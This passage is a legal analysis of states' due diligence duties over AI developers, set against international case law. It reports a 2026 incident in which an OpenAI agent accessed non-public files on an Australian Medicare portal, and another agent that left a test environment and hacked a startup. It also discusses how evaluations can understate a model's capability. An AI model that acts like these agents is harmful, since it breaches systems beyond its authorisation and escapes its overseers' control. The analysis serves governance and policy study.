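Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the convention to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. They could agree to go to the International Court of Justice, but the convention does not let one party take another there without its consent, and it does not create a court of its own.

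A person whose benefits were wrongly stopped could instead complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, after going through the national courts. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the AI treaty's principles can help to interpret and develop human rights standards. If judges accept this, the treaty could influence cases that nobody can bring under it.

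### The objection that the text is too open

Critics said the convention was too general before it opened for signature. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the convention's general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply it differently. Its representatives had been part of the EU's delegation. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who also took part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the principles were too broad and had too many caveats to be easy to enforce.

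According to the explanatory report, the drafters wrote the convention's principles in very general terms so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. The preamble refers to the convention's "framework character" and allows for later instruments on specific issues. The drafters expected governments to make major changes through protocols, which are separate agreements attached to a treaty.

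This has worked before. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer contained few precise duties, but two years later states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. But the negotiators had a fairly small group of chemicals to control, and substitutes were becoming available. AI has far more uses, and governments disagree about which are harmful.

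Judges can also make broad treaty duties more specific, as they did in the 2011 seabed mining opinion and the 2025 climate opinion. The critics' concern is stronger for the AI convention because no court has a standing role in interpreting it. Until states agree on a protocol or bring a case, the conference can only recommend an interpretation, which a reluctant government does not have to adopt.

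### Testing what a system could do

The convention does not expressly require capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, including things it does not do by default. Article 16 mentions testing but does not specify what tests should measure. The rest of the article seems to focus on effects on people, since it requires parties to consider "actual and potential impacts" and take account of the system's context and intended use.

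For the welfare office, a test of effects would check whether the system wrongly flags some groups more often than others. A capability evaluation might test whether the underlying model could break into other government databases if given the right tools. The office does not intend to use it for that, so a test based only on intended use would miss the danger. HUDERIA could miss it too, because it focuses on the setting where people will use a system.

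There is still an argument for reading capability evaluation into Article 16. A government cannot properly assess a system's potential impacts, such as the violation of privacy when medical records are stolen, without knowing what the system can do. Article 12 also requires measures to promote reliability, as appropriate, and the explanatory report includes safety and security under that heading. But "where appropriate" would let a government disagree, and a duty inferred in this way would leave unclear how thorough the test must be.

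The EU's AI Act is much more explicit. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk linked to the most advanced capabilities, to evaluate those models using protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Like a clause on best available techniques, the duty becomes more demanding as testing methods improve. It has applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The EU can cite this duty as one way it carries out the convention, but Article 16 does not oblige Canada or Japan to adopt a similar one.

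## The 2026 breach of an Australian health data portal by an AI agent

A state harmed by a foreign company's AI system must rely mainly on general international law, because the Council of Europe's convention is not in force. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal. The incident did little direct damage, but it raises the question of whether states owe each other diligence over the AI developers on their territory, which no international court has decided.

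### What happened

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as visiting websites or running code, without a person approving each step. The portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November ministers tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the following timeline.

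| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
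| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept its access.

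Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

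Security researchers question whether the agent had to hack anything, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether the event was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". By late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

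Australian ministers have directed their complaints at OpenAI. In their reported statements, they have not accused the United States of breaking international law, and press reports do not mention an American position on the question. Even OpenAI's liability under Australian law is uncertain. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

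### Which duty Australia could invoke

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, accepts that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. Australia would therefore have to complain about the US government's own failure to supervise OpenAI, and would need a primary rule requiring that supervision.

One rule that might apply is from the Corfu Channel case, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, apply it to AI, including AI that private companies use. If the agent ran on servers in the United States, Australia could meet the rule's territorial requirement, but it would have more trouble showing which of its rights the agent infringed.

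On these facts the Corfu Channel argument is weak. The obvious right for Australia to invoke is sovereignty over its government computers, but the Tallinn Manual reports that its experts could not agree on whether an operation that causes no physical damage or loss of function violates sovereignty. They also thought that spying in peacetime does not in itself break international law, though the method might. Australia might therefore have had no clear legal claim if an American intelligence officer had read the same files, and it would be strange if it had a better one because the United States had failed to restrain a company.

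The other candidate is the prevention duty, which Coco and Dias call the no-harm principle. It would help Australia because it covers harm from lawful activities, so Australia would not have to prove that the agent violated a right. But nearly all the modern authority for it concerns the environment, and environmental rules do not apply to AI just because the problems are similar. When the International Court of Justice recognised the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment, it relied on wide acceptance of the practice among states. Australia could not point to similar acceptance of a duty to assess the risks AI agents pose to other countries. Israel has made a comparable objection about cyber operations.

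Coco and Dias reply that the principle is older than environmental law, with roots in disputes over weapons, hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners. They quote a special rapporteur of the International Law Commission, who wrote in 1983 that the topic was never meant to be confined to ecological questions. This shows that the principle could extend to AI, but not that governments have agreed to extend it. If a duty over AI developers does exist, analogy becomes more useful, because a court could reasonably borrow from environmental cases to decide how much care the duty requires.

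The Just Security article is rightly cautious, saying only that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. Under its approach, states would owe that care to foreign companies and individuals as well as to other states. This is sensible because an agent that disrupts a hospital mainly harms patients. But it goes further than the Corfu Channel rule, which protects the rights of states, and the article cites no government that has claimed or accepted such a duty over AI agents.

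### Whether the harm was serious enough

A claim based on the actual damage is weak. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, significant harm means a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or industry. That would be hard to show because Albanese himself described the effects as minor, and the Tallinn Manual's higher threshold would be even harder to meet. Australia did have to repair the portal, set up a taskforce and commission a review, but spending more on investigating a small injury does not make it significant.

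The harm was also non-physical, and the 2001 articles cover only harm through "physical consequences". Coco and Dias argue that customary law is broader. Their examples include lost revenue from the drawing of boundaries, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. The nuclear anxiety stems from a physical hazard, so that example supports compensation for more kinds of loss but does not show that the prevention duty covers activities with no physical effect.

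The point remains unsettled, and a more serious breach could change the answer. If the agent had copied the psychiatric records of 100,000 patients, few people would call that insignificant. Several governments already accept that a cyber operation can do serious harm without physical damage.

Australia has a better argument if it complains about the risk instead of the damage. OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions" of agent runs from training and evaluation. Suppose a developer does two billion runs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a break-in. It should expect about two break-ins, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent if the runs are independent. A failure that is extremely unlikely in any single run can therefore be likely across all of them. It is much harder to estimate how bad the worst break-in would be.

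Coco and Dias think a state breaches the no-harm principle only after harm occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion is more favourable to Australia because the Court held that a state can be responsible whether or not its act causes harm. Australia would still have to persuade a court to apply that reasoning outside environmental law.

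### What the United States knew

Nothing public suggests that the US government knew of the breach in June. OpenAI itself had recorded it only by 12 August. Australia would have to argue that the US government should have known of the danger, and the evidence for this is fairly good, at least in general terms.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and highlighted its cyber security abilities. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate published information about the security implications, which it updated on 30 April (ASD 2026). By July it was also directing organisations to new guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes the United States (ASD 2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister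 and Cabinet (PM&C), states that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago".

A general warning that models can find security flaws would probably be enough for Coco and Dias, even without a specific warning that a developer's own agent would exploit one while researching medical spending. They argue that because AI is known to fail in situations it was not trained for, a state may be deemed to know of harm that results from using it in such situations.

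This premise is too broad. Almost every machine-learning system sometimes meets conditions that its training did not cover, so every government would have constructive knowledge of almost every accident. Their 2021 chapter also mainly concerns narrow systems that make mistakes, such as face recognition that misidentifies people, whereas the agent in June seems to have caused trouble because it was capable. Evidence about what such agents can do and have already done would be a better basis for constructive knowledge than the unpredictability of AI in general.

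Such evidence appeared in July, when OpenAI disclosed that another agent had left a test environment and hacked a startup. The Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* collected experts' reactions. After the disclosure, the US government could hardly have called a similar break-in unforeseeable, but it came too late to show negligence before 19 June.

Australia could invoke either the Corfu Channel rule or the duty of prevention. The Corfu Channel rule is easier to apply to data, but it requires that the state knew or should have known of the act. Under the duty of prevention, knowledge of a risk is enough, but it is doubtful whether that duty covers non-physical harm. If Australia relied on a general risk of harm to data, it would be combining the lower knowledge requirement of the duty of prevention with the Corfu Channel rule's easier application to data.

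The Australian government also received the warnings. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a court considers an injured state's own negligence when deciding on reparation. If the researchers who doubt there was a hack are right, the portal's security would become an issue.

### What the United States could have required

Capacity is the strongest part of Australia's case. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI and ample technical expertise. It could have required developers to keep agents without normal safeguards off the live internet, or to monitor them closely and stop them when they ignored a refusal of access. Coco and Dias suggest testing systems in unforeseen circumstances and building in automatic deactivation and a way for human operators to take over.

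The United States could not easily defend itself by saying that it had no suitable legislation, since the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that excuse from Britain in 1872. American officials had also considered regulating AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, recount that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024, although the state passed a narrower law the following year. A government may have good reasons to reject rules it has considered, but it cannot then claim that it was unable to regulate.

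It is less clear which rules a diligent government would have had by June 2026. The International Law Commission told states to consider the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities. Australia announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator only in November, five months after the breach. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Calling the United States negligent for lacking such rules would be awkward for Australia, which lacked them too. The EU already required companies to evaluate their most advanced models, but one example does not establish a general standard.

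That comparison could change quickly. The Australian government plans to legislate in 2027 and has accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence resembles due diligence, but it would apply to companies under national law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". If several countries adopt such laws, other governments will find it harder to argue that reasonable supervision does not require them.

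### The late notice

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team had recorded it. Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The PM&C review found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. The email went to a public inbox, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The further delay before it reached the prime minister's office occurred within the Australian government.

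This is Australia's best complaint against OpenAI, but it does not automatically apply to the United States. Under the International Law Commission's rule, a state's duty to notify others of an emergency begins only when the state itself learns of the emergency. If OpenAI had told an American agency about the breach in August and the agency had not told Australia, Australia would have a fairly strong argument by analogy with Albania's failure to warn ships about the minefield. No evidence has emerged that any agency knew.

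The United States has conceded that a state must respond to notice of harmful cyber activity, but this would not help Australia here because the agent had finished before anyone could have given notice.

Australia could argue instead that a diligent government would have required developers to report such incidents to it, so that it could warn other states. Whether international law requires this is unsettled, but there is a practical case for it. The PM&C review observes that AI developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour. A government that never asks them for information will usually have none to pass on. The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the 2027 laws may include it. An Australian law would bring Canberra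 warnings only from companies within its reach, whereas an American reporting rule would cover developers where they are based.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues address a far greater danger than the disclosure of statistics files, arguing that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They consider this harm irreversible and its probability greater than zero, though scientists do not agree on how likely it is. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so uncertainty does not excuse delay. They also read the positive duty to protect people under the right to life as including a duty to regulate AI.

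The legal status of precaution is the most doubtful premise. The paper acknowledges that the exact contours of precaution are debated, and the 2011 seabed mining opinion left open whether it is customary law. That opinion's test of "plausible indications" also requires more than a probability above zero, since almost any new technology could meet that lower standard. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court might accept this as a plausible indication, although the survey measures researchers' opinions, not the behaviour of any system.

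A foreign claimant would also have difficulty relying on the right to life. States owe human rights duties chiefly to people within their jurisdiction, and it is not obvious that this includes someone in Sydney harmed by an American company's system. This objection matters less for extinction, because Americans would die too, so a duty that the United States owed to its own population would also protect Australians. The Medicare breach threatened nobody's life, so Australia could use the argument about uncertainty but not the one about the right to life.

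### Compensation without proof of negligence

A diligence claim might also have no court to hear it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia would probably need American consent to sue there. To receive compensation, Australia would then have to prove a breach and show that better supervision would have prevented the loss.

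In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) takes the victim's perspective and argues that AI harms cross borders while liability law mostly operates within them. Tran adds that the source of a failure is hard to trace because companies in many countries adapt the same underlying models. The Medicare incident supports only part of this account. It was uncertain whether Australian law reached OpenAI, which fits Tran's argument about borders, but tracing the agent was not the obstacle, since OpenAI identified and reported it, though late.

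Tran looks to other dangerous or international activities for alternatives. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators had to carry private insurance up to a cap, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. With a similar fund for AI, victims would not have to argue over what the US government knew or should have required.

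Tran proposes no particular scheme and raises a serious objection to public funding. Vaccination benefits the public, whereas AI companies mostly pursue private profit, so a government-backed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies kept the gains. Such a fund would also have done little for Australia. It could have paid for repairs and staff time, but the government's main grievance was that nobody told it about the breach for almost three months.

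## What the cases share, and whether the standard is too vague

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australia would struggle to bring a claim against the United States over the breach, because no rule clearly covers it and it is unclear how much supervision such a rule would require. The older cases raise the same two problems.

| Case | Primary rule | Trigger | Knowledge required | What raises the standard | Harm needed for breach? | Who decides what is enough |
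|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel (1949) | Not knowingly allowing territory to be used against other states' rights | A danger in the state's own waters | Actual knowledge, which judges may infer | Not discussed | Not decided | The Court |
| Danube dams (1997) | Treaty articles on water and nature | Operating the project | Current standards for evaluating risk | New norms and standards | Not decided | The two governments, by negotiation |
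| Bosnian Genocide (2007) | Genocide Convention, Article I | A serious risk of genocide | Knew or should normally have known | Influence over the killers | Yes | The Court, on all the facts |
| Pulp Mills (2010) and San Juan road (2015) | Customary prevention duty and, for the mills, a 1975 treaty | A risk of significant cross-border harm | The state has to find out | Greater risk, better industry technology | No for a missing assessment, apparently yes for damage | The state sets the assessment's content, and the Court checks that it exists |
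| Seabed mining (2011) | "Responsibility to ensure" under the law of the sea | Sponsoring a contractor | Plausible indications of risk | New knowledge, riskier stages of mining | No, except for liability under the Convention | The Seabed Authority's rules set a minimum |
| Whaling (2014) | Treaty exception for research | Issuing permits to kill whales | No separate test | Better non-lethal methods | No | The Court reviews the state's reasons |
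| Climate (2025) | Custom and the climate treaties | A risk of significant harm to the climate | Available science, which states must seek out | Science, technology, capacity, new rules | No | Courts, objectively, relying on IPCC reports |

In the cases other than the whaling case, the state usually had a duty to make an effort, and the judges measured that effort against the danger, what the government knew or could have learned, and what it was able to do. The cases have little else in common. The whaling case is in the table because of how the Court reviewed Japan's reasons.

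The cases differ most on harm. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) does not list damage as a separate element of a wrongful act, so whether harm has to occur depends on the primary rule. This may explain why the genocide judgment differs from the climate opinion, but it does not explain why the San Juan road judgment does, because that judgment and the climate opinion applied the same customary duty. Kenny (2023) recounts that the Court dismissed Nicaragua's claim of damage in 2015 because Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. In the 2025 climate opinion, the Court held that a state can be responsible whether or not its act causes harm. A government that built carelessly but caused no significant harm could have defeated such a claim in 2015 and might lose it today.

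The duty's reach varies too. Albania was responsible for its own waters, but Serbia had to use its influence across a border. Poor states get more leeway over emissions than over seabed mining. A lawyer who applies a sentence about due diligence from one case to another can easily use the wrong threshold.

### Knowing the standard in advance

Critics often complain that a government learns what diligence required only when a court rules against it. In September 2025 Ridings told the Council of Europe's legal advisers that some people had seen the concept's flexibility as giving states discretion, and had dismissed due diligence as "soft law" without much meaning. The worry persists in Friškovec's *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (2026), which asks whether the law of international responsibility is in crisis.

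Kulesza, writing in the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal, calls due diligence a "deliberately flexible standard". There is good reason for this, since a fixed list of safety measures for chemical plants would soon be out of date. But governments that have to obey the standard still face uncertainty about what it requires.

Besson lists six factors that change how much diligence is due: knowledge of the risk, capacity to act, control over the source, the degree of risk, the severity of the potential harm, and the vulnerability or special status of those whom the duty protects. These factors give governments more guidance and make the inquiry more objective, but the list does not settle how much weight each one has. For example, if a poor country has an old chemical plant just upstream of its neighbour's capital, the severity of a possible spill raises the standard, while the country's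 limited capacity lowers it.

Procedural minimums and technical benchmarks are more helpful because officials can check them before acting. Officials can ensure that an impact assessment comes before construction, and they can look up how much pollution per tonne a modern pulp mill should produce. However, this works only where experts have written down good practice. When the Court judged Serbia, for example, it had no comparable reference document on restraining an allied army.

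Another reply is that national courts have long managed with a similar standard. Oyarzábal traces due diligence to common-law ideas of fault and negligence. Few people think the law on car accidents is meaningless because no statute defines careful driving in every situation. The two standards are worded in similarly general terms, but national courts decide accident claims regularly, so drivers and insurers can predict the result of most new ones. An injured pedestrian can also sue without the driver's consent. The International Court of Justice has decided only a handful of diligence disputes since 1949, all between states that had accepted its jurisdiction. Expert bodies and technical documents therefore have to provide much of the detail that national law gets from court decisions.

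The 2025 climate opinion answers part of this complaint. It lists the elements that judges should consider, requires judges to apply them objectively and sets a general standard, "stringent", for the risk as a whole. Ridings told the legal advisers that due diligence could no longer be "all things to all people". But in the same talk she said it was still an open problem that neither the Court nor the law of the sea tribunal had explained what a stringent standard requires beyond a lower one. Governments therefore know fairly well which elements judges will examine, but not how much action judges will require.

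### Political choices behind "reasonable"

Critics also argue that the word "reasonable" presents political choices as legal ones. A test that Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 for American negligence law illustrates their argument. Under this test, a precaution is due if its cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a safety valve costs 2 million dollars a year, and without it there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a spill that would do 100 million dollars of damage to a neighbour's fisheries. The expected loss is 1 million dollars a year, so the test does not require the valve. Now suppose the spill would also destroy a wetland valued at 150 million dollars. The expected loss rises to 2.5 million dollars a year, and the test requires the valve. The result therefore depends on the value assigned to the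 wetland, even though the probability of a spill has not changed.

International courts do not use this formula, but they face the same choice when they ask whether a measure was reasonable. They seldom put a figure on the wetland, so it is harder to see what value they gave it. The choice can also favour one group over another. Oyarzábal points to the practice of Latin American and Caribbean states on foreign investment, and warns against turning due diligence into a privileged standard that gives foreigners more protection than nationals. Under such a standard, a government with too few police to protect every village might have to guard a foreign-owned mine first.

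A fixed rule would also involve a political choice, made by the treaty's negotiators. The objection is therefore about who chooses, and it has some merit because international judges have no electorate. Courts can reduce the problem by requiring a government to explain its choice and then testing the explanation, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's sample sizes. The government still makes the choice, and its citizens and neighbours can at least see what it was.

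The climate opinion only partly answers this criticism. The Court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal of the Paris Agreement, which narrowed what governments could reasonably aim for. It did not decide how to divide the remaining emissions among states, which is probably the most political question.

### Procedure and the appearance of compliance

Critics fear that states will meet the standard on paper while the harm they are supposed to prevent gets worse. A government can pass a law, commission a study, appoint an inspector and claim to have exercised due diligence. Because it never promised an outcome, continuing harm does not prove that it breached its obligation.

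Litigation may make this worse. Argentina and Nicaragua both lost their claims over environmental harm but won on procedure, Argentina because Uruguay had not notified it and Nicaragua because Costa Rica had not done an impact assessment. Lawyers for future claimants will probably look first for a step that the other state omitted, because omissions are easier to prove, and careful governments will make sure that their files are complete. Both sides may then pay more attention to documenting the procedure than to protecting the river.

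Procedural duties are still useful. A timely assessment can lead a government to move a road away from a riverbank, and a neighbouring state can check whether the assessment exists even if it can't measure the sediment. But these duties are a minimum, and a court may mistakenly treat meeting them as sufficient. The arbitrators in the South China Sea case avoided this mistake when they found that China's law protecting endangered species was not enough without enforcement.

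The climate opinion is fairly strong on this point because the Court rejected policies adopted as a formality and treated an omitted procedural step as a possible breach in itself. A state will therefore find it difficult to defend its conduct unless it has both good measures and the paperwork to support them. The Court could not apply this standard to a particular government's record, and it did not make damage easier for claimants to prove.

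### Obligation, principle or standard

Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence is a free-standing obligation that a state can breach directly, a general principle that judges use to interpret rules and fill gaps, or a standard of conduct that applies only when a primary rule calls for it.

Suppose a private firm tampers with the vote count in a neighbouring state's election, and the government of the firm's home state knows about it. If that government did the tampering itself, it would break the rule against intervention in another state's internal affairs. If due diligence is a free-standing obligation, the government must also make reasonable efforts to stop the firm, because the firm's activity harms a right of the neighbour. If due diligence is only a standard, the neighbour must first show that the rule against intervention, or some other rule, requires governments to control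 private firms. If it is a general principle, it would give judges a reason to read such a requirement into the law, but would not guarantee that they do so.

Anne Peters, Heike Krieger and Leonhard Kreuzer, whom Kenny quotes, explain that judges would have to read a general principle of due diligence together with other principles, such as sovereignty and good neighbourliness. They think an obligation of due diligence would probably remain more closely tied to the specific norm it attaches to. They call "standard" a more neutral term that suggests an expectation about conduct.

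Kenny argues strongly that diligence depends on a primary rule. The article finds that judges at the International Court of Justice first identify a treaty or customary rule and only then ask how much care it requires. States plead their cases in the same way. Kenny cites Neil McDonald's 2019 article in the International and Comparative Law Quarterly, which denies that there is a general principle of due diligence, and Alice Ollino, who finds that the Court does not appear to have used due diligence as an independent source of obligations. On this reading, even in the Corfu Channel case, Albania's duty protected ships' established right to pass peacefully through coastal waters.

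This describes the Court's method well, but it does not quite prove that no general duty exists. If a specific rule is enough to decide a case, judges have no need to look for a broader one. A sentence in the Pulp Mills judgment also poses a problem for Kenny, because it traces the customary duty of prevention to "the due diligence that is required of a State in its territory". This suggests that diligence came first and the specific rule grew out of it.

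Governments have also revived the broader view. Ridings reports that many of them rely on the Corfu Channel rule as an obligation in its own right when they explain how international law applies to cyberspace. They still have to identify which rights of other states trigger the obligation, which Ridings considers an open question. This requirement narrows the practical difference between the two views. If the private firm in the example spread false rumours that caused a run on the neighbour's banks, the neighbour might lose under either view, because it is doubtful that states have a right to be free of such rumours.

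The climate opinion calls due diligence "a standard of conduct", which favours Kenny's position, at least for environmental harm. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) describes a similar shift among scholars over recent decades, from seeing due diligence as a primary obligation to seeing it as a standard attached to one. But she told the Council of Europe's advisers that the climate opinions had not addressed the legal character of due diligence.

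Mackenzie-Gray Scott treats due diligence as a secondary rule. This relates to Ridings's question of whether due diligence brings fault back into state responsibility "through the back door", after the International Law Commission left it out of the general rules. James Crawford's commentary on the 2001 articles, which Kenny quotes, gives a reasonable answer, which is that some primary rules require due diligence and others impose strict liability, with no presumption either way. Carelessness therefore matters when a primary rule requires due diligence, and the general rules do not need a separate requirement of fault.

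### The International Law Commission's project

The International Law Association, a private society of lawyers, had already tried to find a common meaning, setting up a study group in 2012. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, asked how far different areas of international law share an understanding of due diligence and what the standard of conduct entails. According to Kenny, the group produced several reports, and an Association conference adopted a resolution in August 2016 that recognised due diligence as relevant in many areas. Oyarzábal, however, told the Commission that the study stopped because the group lacked a workable method for comparing fields. The work did lead to a resolution, but it is much easier to agree that a standard matters in many fields than to agree on what it requires in all of them.

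The Commission placed due diligence on its long-term programme in 2024 and decided on 30 May 2025 to start work, according to its official guide to the topic. The UN General Assembly took note that December. Ridings's introductory first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) surveys practice since the nineteenth century and the Commission's earlier work, sets out the questions to examine, and discusses possible forms for the final product. UNIDIR notes that Ridings acknowledges the confusion over the legal character of due diligence and proposes to identify elements common to international law generally and to its special regimes.

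Oyarzábal's speech of 6 July 2026 gives a good idea of the debate that followed. Many members wanted a fuller account of how due diligence relates to state responsibility. Several raised the question of sources. If the Commission counts only texts that use the words "due diligence", it will have few treaties to study and will leave out Article I of the Genocide Convention. If it also counts texts that use words such as "ensure" and "prevent", it will have to decide which of them call for diligence. Ridings had raised a similar problem in 2025, when she asked whether due diligence obligations and obligations of conduct always coincide.

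Members also opposed a purely uniform standard. Oyarzábal supported three colleagues who wanted the assessment to reflect each state's ability, and added that international cooperation should help states that cannot meet their duties alone. He wanted later reports to cover more regions of the world. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early for the Commission to take a firm position on the main dispute, which concerned the legal character of due diligence.

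The International Law Commission adopted its annual report on 30 July and issued the final version on 14 September, according to its website. The documents in the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* include a draft chapter on due diligence and proposed texts on several other topics, but none on due diligence. Governments began debating the report on 26 October in the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which deals with legal questions. Their comments can count as evidence of what states accept as law, so they could affect the substance of the project as well as its drafting. The Commission's members also face an election in 2027, so a different group may finish the work.

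### Generalising from environmental law

Oyarzábal warned the Commission about modelling a general text on environmental law, which is an obvious choice because it has the most detailed rules on diligence. He thinks the Commission should first compare different fields and periods to find out which elements are common and which depend too closely on one subject. Otherwise, a general text might fit other fields only through "distortion".

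The cases support the warning. Knowledge, capacity and the seriousness of the danger matter in nearly all of them. But an impact assessment presupposes a planned activity that the government can authorise beforehand, so it does not fit a case like the attack on Srebrenica. Notification is also easier to plan for a factory than for a crisis that develops in two days, and the requirement of "significant" harm makes little sense for a duty to protect an embassy.

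The duty not to knowingly allow one's territory to be used against other states' rights is easily confused with the obligation to prevent transboundary harm. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, treats them as the same obligation and traces it to the Trail Smelter case. The article then considers a duty to monitor as part of cyber due diligence. Such a duty may be desirable, but its legal basis depends on which rule it comes from, because only the environmental duty to prevent transboundary harm clearly requires governments to look for risks.

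To keep the rules apart, Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule, the duty not to allow harmful activities, as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its more detailed version for the environment. Due diligence would only be the standard for judging compliance. This would make the vocabulary clearer, but Kenny endorses the view that the name "no harm" is itself misleading, because the duty requires effort and does not forbid all harm. The scheme also leaves open what the no-harm rule requires outside environmental law. In the climate proceedings, several states argued for a duty of diligence that has no minimum level of harm and is not limited to the environment. If the Commission accepted such a duty, it would have to explain how it fits with its own 2001 articles on prevention, which cover only significant harm that activities cause through their physical consequences.

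## What a duty to test AI capabilities would require on this model

A government can do little to prevent harm from an AI system if it does not know what the system can do. If the International Law Commission or a court accepted a duty of diligence over AI developers, much of that duty would therefore concern testing. Whether any primary rule supports such a duty is as doubtful as it was after the Medicare breach, but the older cases are detailed enough to suggest what the duty could contain.

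### Why a low score can mislead

In a capability evaluation, testers give an AI model tasks that require a particular ability, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and count how many it completes. The score depends on the model and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Success is clearer evidence of the ability, unless the model saw the answers during training.

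Testers usually end a model's attempt at a task after a fixed number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores change when testers allow more tokens. The researchers work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five sets of tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and let the models submit more than one answer.

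| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (operating a computer by text commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
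| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, the usual limit captured nearly all the performance that a larger budget could bring out on the software and medical tests, at least with these methods, but missed a good deal on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody could have known about that shortfall from the original scores alone.

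Hacking tests seem especially sensitive to the budget. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Results also depend on elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on some tasks better elicitation made much more difference than a newer model did.

### A proposed duty

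International law contains no duty to test AI capabilities. The duty in the table is a proposal that combines elements courts and the International Law Commission have applied to other activities. The state would owe this duty and could meet it by running the tests itself or by requiring companies to run them and checking their work.

| What the state would have to do | Legal source of the element | What a court could check |
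|---|---|---|
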